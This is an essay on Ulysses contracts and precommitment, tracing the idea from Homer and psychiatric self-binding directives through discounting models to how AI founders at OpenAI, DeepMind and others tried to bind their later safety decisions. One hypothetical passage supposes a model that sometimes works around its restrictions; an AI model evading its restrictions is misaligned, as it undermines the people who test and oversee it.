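# Ulysses contracts and rational precommitment by AI founders

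## What a Ulysses contract is

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement by which a person or organisation limits its own later choices because it expects to choose badly when the time comes. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) orders his crew to tie him to the mast of his ship. Psychiatrists and medical ethicists borrowed it for documents in which patients ask, while well, for treatment they expect to refuse when ill. Economists study the same idea in savings accounts and gym memberships. More recently, the idea has been applied to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Some of their founders said early on that money and competition would distort later decisions about safety, and some set up boards, trusts and written policies that could limit what they did afterwards. The original story contains all of the few parts that determine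 whether such an arrangement works.

### The episode in Homer

In Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (1919 translation), the goddess Circe warns Odysseus that his route home will first take him past the Sirens, who sit in a meadow beside a great heap of bones. Their song lures any sailor who approaches in ignorance. Circe tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew should bind him hand and foot to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they should add more rope.

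Odysseus explains this to the crew before the ship reaches the island. He plugs their ears with wax and they tie him up. The wind drops, so the men have to row past. The Sirens call to him by name and offer him knowledge. They say they know everything that happened at Troy and that whoever listens goes home wiser. Odysseus wants to stay and signals with his eyebrows for the men to free him, but two of them get up and tighten the ropes. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

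The episode has several parts. The first is a precise forecast of where Odysseus's judgment will fail and what he will want when it does. The second is a rope, which takes the bad option away. The third is a crew to hold him to the arrangement, since a man who ties his own knots can usually untie them. The fourth is an order to ignore his later pleas. In an essay called *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Most of the answer is that his first command anticipated his later pleas and told the crew what to do about them.

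The fifth part is the wax, which retellings often treat as a detail. Without it the crew would hear the song too, and nobody on board would be fit to hold the rope. Elster (2000), in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, a book on self-binding that shares its title with Pelc's essay, draws attention to the wax for a different reason: Ulysses bound himself, but he also did something to other people. (Elster had by then come to doubt that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding.)

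Odysseus also had a safer choice. Circe made listening optional, and he could have put wax in his own ears and rowed with the rest. When he passes her advice on to the crew, he says that she told him to listen. The Dickinson College Commentaries describes his talk of sharing the danger as a little hollow, since he alone gets to hear the song. The rope let him hear the song he wanted to hear and escape the death that usually followed.

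### The psychiatric document

Seneca, in *On Anger*, mentions people who have lost control of themselves in sickness and who leave orders that nobody is to obey them when they are ill. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) traces the promotion of the modern version to the 1970s, while *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) places the first discussions in the 1980s, in relation to recurrent mania. The legal scholar Dresser (1982), in *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists*, analysed it as the "voluntary commitment contract", where "commitment" means confinement in a hospital.

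*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes a patient, P, whose case shows why someone would want a Ulysses contract. P is a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder who has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. When well, he knows that the early signs are fast speech, irritability, grandiose ideas and "bible-bashing". He also knows that at this stage he will refuse treatment and will seem too much in control for doctors to force it on him. So he asks them in advance to admit him compulsorily at the first signs, "even if I seem to still have some control". He hates compulsory treatment and expects it to be harrowing, but he wants it early because in his view it has always come too late.

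P's forecast is good because it rests on many earlier episodes, but the means of binding him is weak. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, observe that a written document replaces the physical binding here, and that it is useless unless other people respect it later. Often they will not, or are legally barred from doing so. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells a case from a 1982 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, in which a patient, J.S., consented to a research unit's trial of an experimental drug. When he later refused, the unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override the refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Back on his usual medication, J.S. learned what had happened and begged for another chance.

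The law has changed only a little since then. Lundahl and colleagues report that in the United States such documents are advisory, and a doctor can override them in an emergency. The Netherlands has had a statute for binding directives since 2008, but van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, found that few patients complete one and that doctors rarely give compulsory care based on one. The researchers partly blame the lengthy and complex legal procedures, which also protect patients from misuse of the directives.

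There seems to be demand for Ulysses contracts. Gergel and colleagues analysed a British survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, of whom 77% thought a self-binding statement a good idea. Fewer than 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list took part, so the survey may well overstate support. Among the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89% said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill, which is the defining reason for a Ulysses contract. Of the 65 opponents who explained their rejection, 40% said that their thinking when unwell is valid.

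That disagreement matters most where the later self is legally competent. Standing and Lawlor distinguish contracts that take effect after a person has lost competence from those that take effect while the person still has it. The first kind is much less controversial. Lundahl and colleagues argue that, under the second kind, a caregiver who overrides a competent patient is being paternalistic even if the patient asked to be overridden. Standing and Lawlor reply that competence comes in degrees, and that a person who is relapsing may pass the usual test but still be less competent than when they signed. A founder who changes his mind under commercial pressure would pass any test of competence, so a contract meant to bind him would be of the second, disputed kind.

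### Precommitment, and three things that resemble it

*Precommitment*, or *self-binding*, means deliberately limiting one's own later options or making some of them less attractive. A *commitment device* is a means of doing this, such as a contract, a deposit, a delay, or a delegate with the power to say no. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the economics, distinguishes "hard" commitments, which carry real penalties or rewards, from "soft" ones, whose consequences are mostly psychological. For example, a savings account that forfeits its interest after a missed deposit is a hard commitment, while a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is a soft one. The hardest commitments remove an option altogether, as when Ulysses is tied to the mast.

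A plan is weaker than any of these because it leaves the later options unchanged. Homer gives an example a few lines after the Sirens, when Odysseus has to pass Scylla, a monster with six heads. Circe has told him not to arm himself against her because there is no defence. He forgets the instruction, puts on his armour, takes two spears and goes to stand on the foredeck. Circe's instructions about the Sirens were equally clear, but that time he was tied up and could not act against them.

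Some philosophers think a plan can be enough without a commitment device. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou uses "resoluteness" for the willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with what one now prefers, and examines arguments that a rational agent can have it. If those arguments succeed, a commitment device is a roundabout way of doing what a resolute person could do without one, and people need devices only to make up for a failure of rationality. This is little help to someone who doubts his own future resolve, but it does explain why a founder might sincerely see no need for a device.

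A promise is closer to precommitment. It gives another person a claim, and breaking it can bring shame or damage a reputation, so it is at least a soft commitment. How much it binds depends on what happens after a breach and on who can waive it. If the person who made the promise can also revise its terms, very little besides embarrassment keeps them to it.

Finally, a prediction alone does not change anyone's options. Circe's warning would have been just as true if Odysseus had done nothing about it. A founder who says "the money will affect our judgment" has made the prediction that a Ulysses contract needs, but has not yet limited anyone's options.

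### Binding oneself to protect oneself, and binding oneself to move others

People also bind themselves to strengthen their bargaining position, even when they trust their later judgment. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in a 1956 essay how a bargainer can gain by making his own options worse. In one of his examples, a house buyer would pay up to $20,000 and the seller would accept $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. If he shows the seller the bet, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

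This purpose differs from Odysseus's. The buyer expects to give way later for good reasons, not because he is confused, and the seller knows this. The seller must also know about the bet for it to help the buyer, whereas the ropes would have held Odysseus even if the Sirens had never noticed them. Bryan and colleagues' example of the strategic kind is the "doomsday device" in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which answers any nuclear attack by destroying everything, though nobody who builds such a machine wants it to go off. Elster remarks that people precommit against anger, and that they also precommit themselves *to* anger to get their way.

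Bryan and colleagues use the term "commitment device" only for arrangements aimed at oneself. The wider usage, which also covers Schelling's cases, is more convenient for companies, where the purposes mix; "Ulysses contract" then means only the self-protective kind. The terms of an arrangement do not show which kind it is. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a season pass to the opera, which may be a commitment device if the buyer wants to hold herself to a plan of becoming more cultured, but not if she wants to keep her husband from a football game. They conclude that one has to know the motive, which is difficult for anyone judging a company from outside. A public pledge to withhold dangerous products might restrain the founders later or reassure recruits and regulators now, and the wording could be identical.

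### The companies, and the decision a founder might want to settle early

Four companies come up repeatedly in this context. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind started as DeepMind, an independent London company, and is now Google's main AI laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024. The company's stated plan was to release no product before it had built a safe "superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people.

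Suppose one of these companies has trained a model that customers would pay a great deal for, but the safety tests are inconclusive. Perhaps the model sometimes works around its restrictions, and nobody knows how often it would do so in ordinary use. Waiting three months would allow better tests, but the company would lose sales, a rival could release a model in the meantime, and conversations with investors would be harder. These drawbacks are immediate and easy to count, and they fall on the people making the decision, many of whom own shares. The benefit of waiting is a somewhat lower chance of harm, mostly to outsiders, and if the delay does prevent an accident, nobody will see that it did. Because the test results are unclear, the people deciding can convince themselves that the model is safe enough to release now.

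A founder can see this coming years ahead, when there is no model to delay and little money at stake. It would be reasonable to want the rule fixed then, or to give the decision to someone else. The founder also resembles Odysseus in a less flattering way, because a safer option exists. Someone who feared the pull of this technology could decline to build it, whereas a Ulysses contract suits people who want to build it anyway and hope to avoid harm.

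Nothing the Sirens sang gave Odysseus a good reason to stop, so his crew lost nothing by ignoring him. The pressures on an AI company, however, can include good reasons to change course as well as temptation. A founder who says "If we wait, a less careful company will set the pace" may be making an excuse, and may also be right. Founders also have a harder time finding people who can hold them to the commitment. Employees and investors with shares in the company face the same temptation as the founder, so the job would have to go to people with no financial stake in the launch and enough power to stop it.

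## What a self-binder must believe about its later self

A founder who faces inconclusive safety tests and a tempting launch has a reason to bind himself in advance only if he holds four beliefs. He must expect to choose something other than what he now thinks best. He must attribute the change to distortion rather than learning, since if his later self will simply know more, he should want the later choice to stand. He must doubt that his later self will notice the distortion and correct for it. And he must know of a binding device that will work, with drawbacks he can accept. Someone who lacks only this last belief is not necessarily a hypocrite, since, as Andreou points out, a suitable device may be hard to identify or obtain, and people can procrastinate over looking for one.

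Unlike P, the electrician with bipolar disorder, the founder of a new company has no record of earlier lapses, so he must predict what might go wrong. He may become impatient, his values may change, or he may come to believe things that are false. His case for binding his later self is much stronger for some of these changes than for others.

### Impatience

The economist Robert Strotz used the lines about tightening Odysseus's bonds as the epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He asked whether a person who has made the best possible plan will follow it if he is free to reconsider, even when everything turns out as he expected. In general he will not, because of how he discounts the future. In Strotz's model, a person at time τ weights the satisfaction he will get at a later date t by λ(t − τ), which depends only on how far away that date is, so the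 weight changes as the date approaches.

The plan remains the preferred one on reconsideration only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, so that each extra year of distance reduces the weight by the same proportion. A person who discounts like this in 1956 compares 1957 with 1958 exactly as he will in 1957. If the weight takes any other form, he is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that the plan that was best when he made it is no longer the one he prefers when he has to act on it. Strotz noted that the decision-maker could be a firm as well as a person.

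Most people seem to give the present extra weight, which is called *present bias*. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes most people are apt to put the work off. Ericson and Laibson, in *Intertemporal Choice* (2018), report that researchers have moved on from asking whether steady discounting describes people accurately to asking which model best explains the departures from it.

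In the simplest of these models, a person gives everything after the present the same reduced weight. Suppose that this weight is 0.5 for the founder, and that delaying a release costs a company 6 at date 1 and prevents harm worth 10 at date 2.

| Who evaluates the delay | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The founder at date 0 | 0.5 × (10 − 6) | +2 |
| The founder at date 1 | (0.5 × 10) − 6 | −1 |
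| The founder at date 1, as he pictures himself if he expects a weight of 0.7 | (0.7 × 10) − 6 | +1 |

At date 0 the loss and the benefit from delay both lie in the future, so the founder halves both and favours the delay. At date 1 the loss is immediate and counts in full, so he releases the model, even though he has learned nothing new. If he foresees this at date 0, he should be willing to give up as much as 2 for a device that enforces the delay.

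The founder still chooses to wait at date 1 only if the weight is above 0.6. A founder who expects a weight of 0.7 therefore predicts that he will wait, sees no need to bind himself, and then releases. Laibson (2018) calls such people "partial naifs" because they know they will be biased but underestimate by how much. A smaller mistake can also make his plan fail. If he expects a weight of 0.55, he correctly predicts that he will want to release, but he thinks a fine of 0.6 would stop him, when it would actually take a fine of more than 1.

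O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that only sophisticated people, who foresee their own bias, would want to restrict their later options. They see signs of both sophistication and naivety in people's behavior. But sophistication is not always an advantage when no commitment device is available. Suppose a product improves with testing, so that releasing it in the first, second, third or fourth quarter is worth 4, 7, 11 or 18 to the founder. He again weights everything after the present by 0.5. A naive founder expects to hold out for the 18, which he values at 9 until the last quarter arrives. He waits through the first two quarters but releases the product in the third, when he can have 11 at once.

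A sophisticated founder foresees that he would give in at the third quarter. Waiting in the second quarter is therefore worth only 5.5 to him, so he would release then for 7. Because he foresees this too, he values waiting in the first quarter at 3.5 and releases immediately for 4. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this "unwinding" to the way cooperation collapses in a game with a known last round. The same founder would gladly wait if a device held him to the fourth quarter, but without one, expecting to rush the release later gives him a reason to rush it now.

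Strotz observed that people who resolve to be austere tend to schedule it for later, planning to start saving next month or to make the next drink their last. Andreou describes the same pattern as a conflict between a person's successive selves, each of whom wants the long-term goal but would rather leave the necessary sacrifices to the others. A company faces this choice repeatedly, so a founder could sincerely intend to be strict from the next model onwards, and intend it again each time. Shefrin (2025) adds that people decide in advance which risks they would accept, then change their minds as events unfold.

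### Changed values

An impatient founder still cares about the same things, whereas the young Russian described by the philosopher Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) knows that his ideals may fade. He is a nineteenth-century socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as someone else.

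The wife has the same role as Odysseus's crew, but the forecast is less secure than his because not every foreseeable change of values is a corruption. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) imagines Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting. Mark has noticed that slightly older boys stop feeling this way, and he expects the same to happen to him. Verbeek thinks it would be silly for Mark to take precautions. What is good for him at eleven may not be good for him at sixteen, and he has no reason to distrust the judgment he will have by then.

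To treat his own case differently, the Russian has to believe that owning the land, rather than any argument about it, will change his mind. He could check whether socialists who inherit nothing also lose their ideals by forty. If they do, experience may have taught them something, but if only the heirs do, the estates are the more likely cause. A founder whose colleagues came to think AI less dangerous after receiving valuable shares could similarly check whether people with the same knowledge and no shares also changed their minds.

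Even good evidence about what caused the values to change would not prove that the later values are worse. The young man got his ideals from somewhere too, perhaps from friends who owned no land. A forecast of changed values is therefore a weaker basis for binding oneself than a forecast of impatience.

### Distorted belief

A founder could also remain patient and idealistic and still get the facts wrong, by coming to believe that a model is safe because he wants to release it. To bind himself for this reason, he has to distrust beliefs that he does not yet hold. This conflicts with a principle known as *Reflection*, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 and defended against the example of Ulysses in a later paper. van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, gives the version for precise probabilities as

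P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x

where P is the person's probability now and pₜ is the probability he will have at a later time t. In words: supposing that he will later have probability x for A, his probability for A on that supposition should be x now. It follows that if he is sure to have some precise probability for A later, his present one should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely he thinks each is.

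Van Fraassen argues for the idea with the example of a weather forecaster. At six in the evening, the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, but his own procedures for using the overnight data will bring the figure below 20% by morning, whatever the data are. Something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast or the procedures.

This lets a founder distinguish expected learning from expected bias. Suppose he is 70% confident that a model is safe to release. If he thinks testing is equally likely to leave him at 95% or 45%, the average is 70%, which gives him no reason to distrust his later self. If he thinks it is equally likely to leave him at 95% or 75%, the average is 85%, which is 15 points higher than he can justify today. Either he should be more confident now, or he expects to be biased later.

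Someone who binds himself against biased belief accepts that he will be biased. He might think that if he feels 95% sure on launch day that the model is safe, the chance that it is safe is only 80%. He therefore rejects Reflection for his launch-day beliefs. If he accepted it for them, he would have to treat his later confidence as a better-informed version of his own, and he could not cite distorted belief as a reason to restrain it. He must also expect his errors to lean in a particular direction, because, as van Fraassen points out, expecting to be fallible violates Reflection only if one can foresee which way the errors will lead.

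Critics of Reflection have found many cases in which a reasonable person seems to violate it. In Talbott's example, a person is sure that he had a croissant for breakfast today but knows that in a year he will have forgotten and will think it unlikely. Other cases involve mind-altering drugs or, in Skyrms's example, a worm that infests a person's mind. Jeffrey proposed limiting the principle to changes of mind that the person himself regards as reasonable. Philosophers now generally agree that Reflection, as a rule about how far to trust one's later beliefs, does not apply to people who expect to reason badly.

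Van Fraassen wanted to keep Reflection without amendment. He imagines scientists who discover that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and one of them learns that his own diet will have the deficiency for the next five years. According to van Fraassen, this scientist should say that, having been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than simply predict that he will become a materialist. If the deficiency is too strong for him to do this, what he says in five years will not express a real opinion of his, and Reflection does not cover it.

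Neither answer suits the founder well. On launch day he will be sober and articulate and will have considered the matter, so it would be strange to say that he has no opinions. The promise to take care fits better, but a self-binder doubts that he will keep it. Van Fraassen shows how such a promise might work with people who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains. When their condition gets worse, they require more pain before they predict rain. A founder could demand stronger evidence of safety as a launch gets closer, and if he could do this reliably he would not need a binding device. But the chilblain sufferers find out the next day whether it rained. A founder who skips a precaution usually sees no harm result, so he rarely gets the feedback he would need to correct himself. Jeffrey's amendment fits him better, because it lets him trust his later beliefs in general but make an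 exception for those he forms under pressure to launch.

### When a plan unravels without any distortion

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a good plan can fail even if nobody becomes impatient, changes values or believes anything false. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain, so the government would like to announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the best thing a well-meaning government can do. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the defences. Each later decision is correct given what has happened by then, so the government's mistake, if it made one, was leaving itself free to make those decisions.

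Suppose a careful company in a race announces that it will hold back any model with inconclusive tests, hoping that its rival will then feel able to slow down. If the rival believes the announcement and slows down, the company can release first. Without having changed her values or misread the situation, its founder may honestly think the remaining risk is worth taking to keep a careful company in the lead. The rival can work this out in advance, so it does not slow down, and the founder then has even less reason to wait.

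Good intentions on both sides would not necessarily help. Andreou discusses an example of Vanderschraaf's in which shipwreck survivors have one biscuit left. Each is so selfless that he leaves it all to the others, and they all starve. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone. It can arise whenever people's aims differ, even if no one is selfish. Two founders who each believe that the world would be safer with their own company ahead could both hurry for the public's sake.

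A founder can find out which problem she has by imagining that her earlier self knew every fact her later self will know. In the worked example of impatience, the earlier founder already knows all the facts and still wants the delay. In the race, the earlier founder would look at the rival's position and agree to the release. She would only wish she had been able to commit herself when it could still have influenced the rival.

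The remedies differ too. An impatient founder can bind herself in private, but a founder in a race, like Schelling's house buyer, needs her rival to see and believe her commitment. If she binds only herself and the rival keeps going, she may lose the lead and prevent nothing. A promise to wait if the others wait makes more sense for her than a promise to wait regardless. Many founders probably have both problems, and then the race gives them a respectable reason to act on their impatience.

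### Why the earlier self should win

A founder knows less when signing a Ulysses contract than when later wanting to be released from it, having by then seen the model, the test results and what rivals did. Pelc asks his students which Ulysses the shipmates should trust. That question is harder to answer for a founder than for Homer's Ulysses, because Circe had already given Ulysses the relevant facts. Pelc discussed the politics of self-binding in the University of Oxford's *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture* in November 2025. The abstract gives examples of governments that sabotage their own plans, such as by printing money before an election, and raises the question of when self-imposed constraints increase freedom and when they become "a form of domination".

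Consistency alone cannot show which founder in the worked example is right. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin 1991) draws on Elster's distinction between a "thin" theory of rationality, which requires only that a person's choices fit together, and a "broad" one, which requires that the beliefs and desires behind them be rational. By the thin standard, neither founder is irrational, since each chooses correctly given his weights at the time. Anyone who sides with the earlier founder needs the broad theory and has to show what is wrong with the later founder's weights or beliefs.

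One approach is to count selves. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes from a "long-run perspective", meaning what a fully informed person would now wish for her future behaviour. Paglieri, in *Ulysses' will* (2012), proposes maximising expected utility over all of a person's successive selves. Both methods favour the delay in the worked example, because the founder wants it at date 0, will be glad of it at date 2, and objects only at date 1. Impatience is therefore the easiest case for a self-binder. Counting selves gives the Russian a much weaker case for binding himself, because he may be a landowner for forty years and a young socialist for only a few.

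Parfit's Russian would reply that the landowner is not really him. Parfit takes this seriously, and thinks the wife might reasonably feel that only the young man she promised could release her. But if the landowner is someone else, the young man is giving away another person's property. Parfit also argued that great imprudence can be morally wrong, because we should not do to our later selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. His example supports the wife in keeping her promise more than it supports the husband in asking for it.

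Strotz doubted that the question has an answer. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over. Strotz did not claim to know what to think of an irrevocable trust whose maker tries to revoke it. But he suggested letting people make binding decisions about periods that start a couple of years away. Someone deciding in 1955 how to divide money between 1960 and 1970 gains nothing immediately either way, so he can probably judge fairly.

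This favours a founder who signs before there is a model to sell, unless signing brings an immediate reward. Strotz also counted buying on credit as precommitment, and noted that it often gives the present self a pleasure that later selves have to pay for. A safety pledge that attracts researchers and goodwill this year but requires no sacrifice until a launch several years later is somewhat similar, so the earlier self who signs it is not a neutral judge.

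A bad release would mostly harm outsiders rather than either of the founder's selves, so what matters is which self will judge the outsiders' interests better. Verbeek discusses a fitting proposal by den Hartogh, who compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. A patient has reason to follow them because the doctor is in a better position to judge. The orders lose their authority if the patient learns something that would have changed them, or if a last-minute mistake is no longer a danger.

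On this view, the earlier founder has authority over only some questions. The later founder knows far more about what the model can do, but the earlier one is probably the better judge of how much risk to strangers a given amount of revenue can justify, and of how much evidence to demand before a release. The earlier founder therefore has a good claim to set the standard, but a poor claim to decide in advance whether a model meets it. How much freedom she should leave her later self to respond to new facts also depends on how valuable that freedom is.

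### Whether resolve can replace the rope

Philosophers who think resoluteness can replace a commitment device defend it in different ways. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), argued that a rational chooser can adopt a plan because it is best as a whole and then carry it out. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), put more emphasis on the skill of not reconsidering. In his account, temptation often changes what people judge best as well as what they want, so someone who reconsiders will sincerely believe that giving in is best, and will give in.

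Verbeek reports Elster as holding that an earlier decision cannot bind a person who still has the option to break it. If a person's preference is simply whatever he chooses when he has the choice, he cannot choose against it, and the only remedy is to remove the option beforehand. Verbeek disagrees. In his version of the story, Ulysses is an office worker on his way home to Penelope, and the Sirens is a bar where his friends are drinking. He decides beforehand to walk past. When his friends call out, he finds that he would now rather join them, but he has good reason to distrust a preference formed in a hurry on the pavement, and his earlier decision gives him a reason to ignore it.

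The usual objection is that people cannot create reasons just by making decisions, because otherwise any foolish decision would justify itself. Verbeek answers with the example of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Jane if it lands tails. Once it lands tails, fairness requires her to give Jane the treat because of what she decided. The example shows that some decisions create reasons, but not that a decision can restrain someone who badly wants to break it.

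Verbeek accepts that limit. People who expect a real change in what is good for them, like Mark, should not commit themselves at all. Those who expect their judgment to be clouded can rely on a firm decision. Those who expect to be unable to act on that decision need an external constraint, like Ulysses's rope.

New information is a particular problem for a founder who relies on resolve. In Verbeek's account, a plan resists reconsideration unless something new turns up, and in an AI company something new turns up every week, such as a rival's release, another round of tests, or a worried investor. Verbeek thinks it can be rational to stick to the plan even then, if time is short and a mistake is likely. But the later founder, whose judgment was the original worry, decides whether the news is important enough to reopen the question.

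A founder's resolve also covers only her own decisions. She can resolve not to release a model before its tests are clear, but she cannot make that resolution for a co-founder who disagrees with her or a chief executive who replaces her.

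## What AI founders said would happen to their judgment

AI founders often predicted that money, power or competition would lead to bad decisions about AI, but they usually meant other people's decisions. The plainest admission that money had affected the founders' own judgment is in a private 2017 email about a negotiation rather than the safety of a model.

The founders expressed three fears: that their values would change, that their assessment of risk would become distorted and, most often, that they would face pressure that would sway even an honest decision-maker. They seldom separated these fears, so many of the labels below are inferences from the remedies they proposed.

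| Date | Who | What they predicted | What they feared | Whose judgment they distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DeepMind's founders | Google might misuse sole control of very advanced AI | Pressure (inferred) | The new owner's |
| June 2015 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Researchers would have a conflict if their wealth depended on what they built | Distorted assessment (inferred) | The researchers' |
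| September 2017 | Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Elon Musk would keep absolute control despite intending to give it up | Changed values (inferred) | A co-founder's |
| September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | Expected wealth had already stopped them from raising the problem of control | Distorted assessment | Their own |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | A late race would leave too little time for safety | Pressure | Every developer's, including OpenAI's (inferred) |
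| 2023 | Altman | Unlimited returns would give OpenAI a reason to take catastrophic risks | Pressure | OpenAI's later leaders' (inferred) |
| 2024 | Brian Israel, Anthropic's lawyer | Commercial pressure could force a launch before anyone was sure of a model's safety | Pressure | The investors' and later managers' (inferred) |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence's founders | Short-term commercial pressure would interfere with safety | Pressure | Their own company's (inferred) |

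### DeepMind and its buyer

DeepMind's founders wanted to bind Google, so they asked for an ethics board as part of the deal when Google bought their company in 2014. 9to5Google, summarising a 2019 article in the magazine *1843*, reports that the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the purchase. The agreement would give an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI is, roughly, an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Outsiders didn't know who sat on the board, but all three founders were rumoured to be members.

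If the rumour was right, the agreement shifted the decision from Google towards the founders, so it would have protected them from Google's judgment but not from their own.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure that would give it more independence, partly because its founders thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks. By then DeepMind relied on Google for money and computing power, and it could not loosen Google's control without Google's consent.

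The agreement also covered only who would control AGI, but the pressure DeepMind soon faced came from a rival's chatbot. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* quotes his conclusion that the incentives for gradualism "crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. Five months later, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime."

### OpenAI's plans in 2015

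Sam Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator when he wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, in May 2015. He thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The exchange appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong compilation of messages from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and from OpenAI's own releases. (KTVU's *Live updates* reported in May 2026 that the judge had accepted a jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims.)

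In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide what that required when it was unclear. Researchers could become rich, but through shares in Y Combinator, so their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Altman thought this "should eliminate some of the conflict". He added that whoever ran the research team probably should not sit on the governance board.

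These precautions are consistent with a fear of biased judgment, because a researcher whose wealth does not depend on a model has less reason to persuade himself that it is safe. This is an inference, since Altman did not say what the conflict was. He also aimed the precautions at employees, while giving himself one of the five deciding votes.

By November, Altman instead wanted a board of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research director, with two outsiders to be added later. The bylaws would require the board to approve any technology that might endanger humanity before its release. Altman had chosen to pay people partly in Y Combinator stock to avoid a conflict of interest, but Musk objected that this "muddies the alignment of incentives".

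OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit whose research was "free from financial obligations" and could therefore focus better on doing good. It said the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". This implies a prediction that an institution with shareholders would find that harder. OpenAI also said people should have access to AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The full phrase appears in Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), but OpenAI's website now has only "as possible".

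The announcement is weaker evidence than the June email of what the founders feared. Three days before it came out, Musk told Altman that its whole point was "to attract top talent". Idealistic researchers would like to hear that OpenAI was free of financial pressure whether or not its founders worried about it. Money also mattered from the start. On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits "massive counteroffers", and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

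### What Sutskever and Brockman admitted

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk's own email of 13 September describes a milder arrangement, in which he would "unequivocally have initial control" but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members, of whom he would control about a quarter.

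Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, recorded in August that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, seemed to have one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. The agreement had to ensure that power would be shared after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the founders in the meantime.

On 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that, as the company made real progress, they expected him to keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". Their evidence was that he insisted on being chief executive even though he said he hated the role. They were explicitly predicting time inconsistency, though in Musk rather than in themselves. They did not accuse him of lying about his intentions, or say whether power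 would change his values or bring out values he already had.

Their remedy was to avoid creating a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI, so threatening to quit would give them little power. They also said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

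Sutskever and Brockman then admitted that the prospect of financial return in two or three years had driven their own decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because their shares seemed good enough, "so why worry?" They could therefore base a forecast on an actual lapse, which most founders of young companies cannot do. Expecting to be rich had kept them from thinking about whether Musk's control would be safe, rather than convincing them that it would be. A founder who checked only her conclusions for bias would have missed this distortion.

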